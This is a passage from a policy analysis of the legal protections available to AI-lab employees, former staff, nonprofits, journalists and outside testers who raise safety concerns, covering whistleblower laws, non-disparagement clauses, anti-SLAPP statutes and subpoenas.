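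Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, could weaken the protections staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, has been reworking it to override only weaker state laws. The effect on SB 53's whistleblower sections would depend on the final wording. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive either way, but companies might have fewer safety duties under state law, leaving staff with fewer violations to report.

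### Former staff and their contracts

No federal law bans non-disparagement clauses in general. Several laws limit them:

- The SEC's rule stops a company from using one to block a report to the agency.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report suspected lawbreaking.
- The Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents companies from enforcing clauses signed before a dispute to silence people about sexual harassment or assault.
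- In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board held that employers break labour law by offering severance agreements with very broad non-disparagement terms. The ruling doesn't protect most managers, and a later board can reverse it.

California goes further. Since 2022, a separation agreement there has had to leave people free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace.

These laws mostly protect former employees who report something illegal. They give little help to someone who thinks a company is lawfully building a dangerous product and wants to say so in a newspaper. A company could probably still pay a senior researcher in California to promise not to publish that opinion. OpenAI gave up most of its non-disparagement terms in 2024, but the law did not clearly require it to.

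### Nonprofits and journalists

Most states have laws against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are meant to silence speech by making it expensive. Under California's version, a critic can ask the court early in the case to strike a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it has a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, it must pay the critic's legal fees, which makes it easier for critics to find lawyers who will wait for payment.

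These laws work less well in federal court. Judge Charles Breyer used California's law to strike out X's state-law claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but the law did not cover the federal hacking claim, which he dismissed on ordinary grounds. Media Matters could not use the Texas law when X sued it in federal court in Texas, because the federal appeals court covering the state had ruled in 2019 that the law doesn't apply in federal cases. Congress has not passed a national version, so a company that can choose where to sue may avoid the strongest protections.

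Anti-SLAPP laws also do little against a subpoena, because the recipient faces no claim that a judge could strike out. Encode and The Midas Project had to rely on the ordinary right to object and, potentially, on the First Amendment's protection for political groups. Anti-SLAPP laws would not have helped CANI against OpenAI's complaint to California's campaign-finance regulator either. If CANI had sued over the complaint, OpenAI could have used the anti-SLAPP law in its own defense, because complaining to the government is protected speech.

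Many states, including California, let journalists refuse to name their sources, but there is no federal statute that does so.

**Free lawyers** can matter more than any of these rules. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press helps journalists without charge, and Encode found lawyers who worked for free. But a small group has to find them before the deadline for objecting to a subpoena, often about two weeks. Liability insurance can pay for a defence against a lawsuit, though not every policy covers the cost of answering a subpoena. Tyler Johnston's failed applications suggest that a group has to buy insurance before a dispute starts.

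### What companies promise

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 compared seven AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had not. The institute campaigns on AI risk and OpenAI later subpoenaed it, but this finding was favourable to OpenAI and easy to check. The finding is more than a year old, and some of the other companies may have published their policies since.

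A company's unpublished internal policy may be good, but outsiders can't tell whether it covers contractors, who investigates a complaint against the chief executive, or whether the company has followed it. SB 53 requires large developers to have a "reasonable" internal process but doesn't define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that staff may not trust a reporting channel run by the company's own lawyers, who have to put the company's interests first.

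In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. This promise covers public criticism, which most American whistleblower laws don't. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and an employee might struggle to enforce it in court.

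### Does publicity work better?

OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements within six days of Vox's first report in May 2024. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this and say the law offered little protection.

After Nathan Calvin's account of the subpoenas spread widely in October 2025, Jason Kwon defended them, and OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn any. It also doesn't seem to have asked a court to enforce them against the nonprofits. Publicity may be part of the reason, or the lawyers may have run out of time.

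Several things may explain the difference. The exit agreements threatened OpenAI's own staff, whom it needed to keep, while the subpoenas affected outsiders. The company lost little by giving up a power it says it had never used. Withdrawing a subpoena mid-lawsuit might have looked like an admission and helped Elon Musk. The leaked contracts also made it hard for OpenAI to dispute what it had demanded, whereas it could offer a partly reasonable explanation for the subpoenas.

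Two cases from one company, both of which attracted unusual attention, can't show which of these reasons mattered most. They show that publicity can bring quick results where the law is weak, but that a critic can't count on it. Reid Southen, for example, publicised his first ban from Midjourney, and the company banned him again.

Publicity also usually comes after the harm. It works best for people with documents and a large audience. An employee who seeks it may lose the legal protection they would have had if they had reported privately.

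### One concern, three critics

Suppose three people in California discover that a large developer's new model will give expert help with a biological weapon if a user phrases the request in a certain way. One is on the company's safety team, one left last year, and one is an independent tester who used an ordinary paid account. Each publishes the same accurate description of the problem online, without revealing the phrasing or any trade secret. None has told the government.

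| | Employee | Former employee | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest penalty | Dismissal | A claim for breach of contract | Loss of the account |
| Does a whistleblower law protect the post? | No | No | No |
| Other protection | Perhaps labour law, if colleagues acted together over working conditions | Limits on non-disparagement clauses; the anti-SLAPP law | The anti-SLAPP law if sued; a safe harbor if the company offers one |
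| What if they had told the attorney general first? | SB 53 would protect the report, but not the post | The company could hardly enforce a contract against the report, but might against the post | No protection for the account |

The employee has the most to gain from reporting privately first. If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without the report. It could still argue that it fired her only for the post, which broke its rules on speaking to the public, and it might win.

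A former employee's protection depends mostly on what they signed. If they are bound only by confidentiality, they can publish what they worked out from public information, but not what they learned at work. If they also accepted a non-disparagement clause in return for severance, an anti-SLAPP law might not protect them, because a company with a valid contract may be able to show it has a realistic chance of winning.

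The tester is free to publish and has no job or severance to lose. But the company can close her account the same day, and unless it has promised not to, she probably has no legal way to get it back. If she had been the company's contractor in New York, section 740 might have protected her for reporting to the state, but it does not cover customers.
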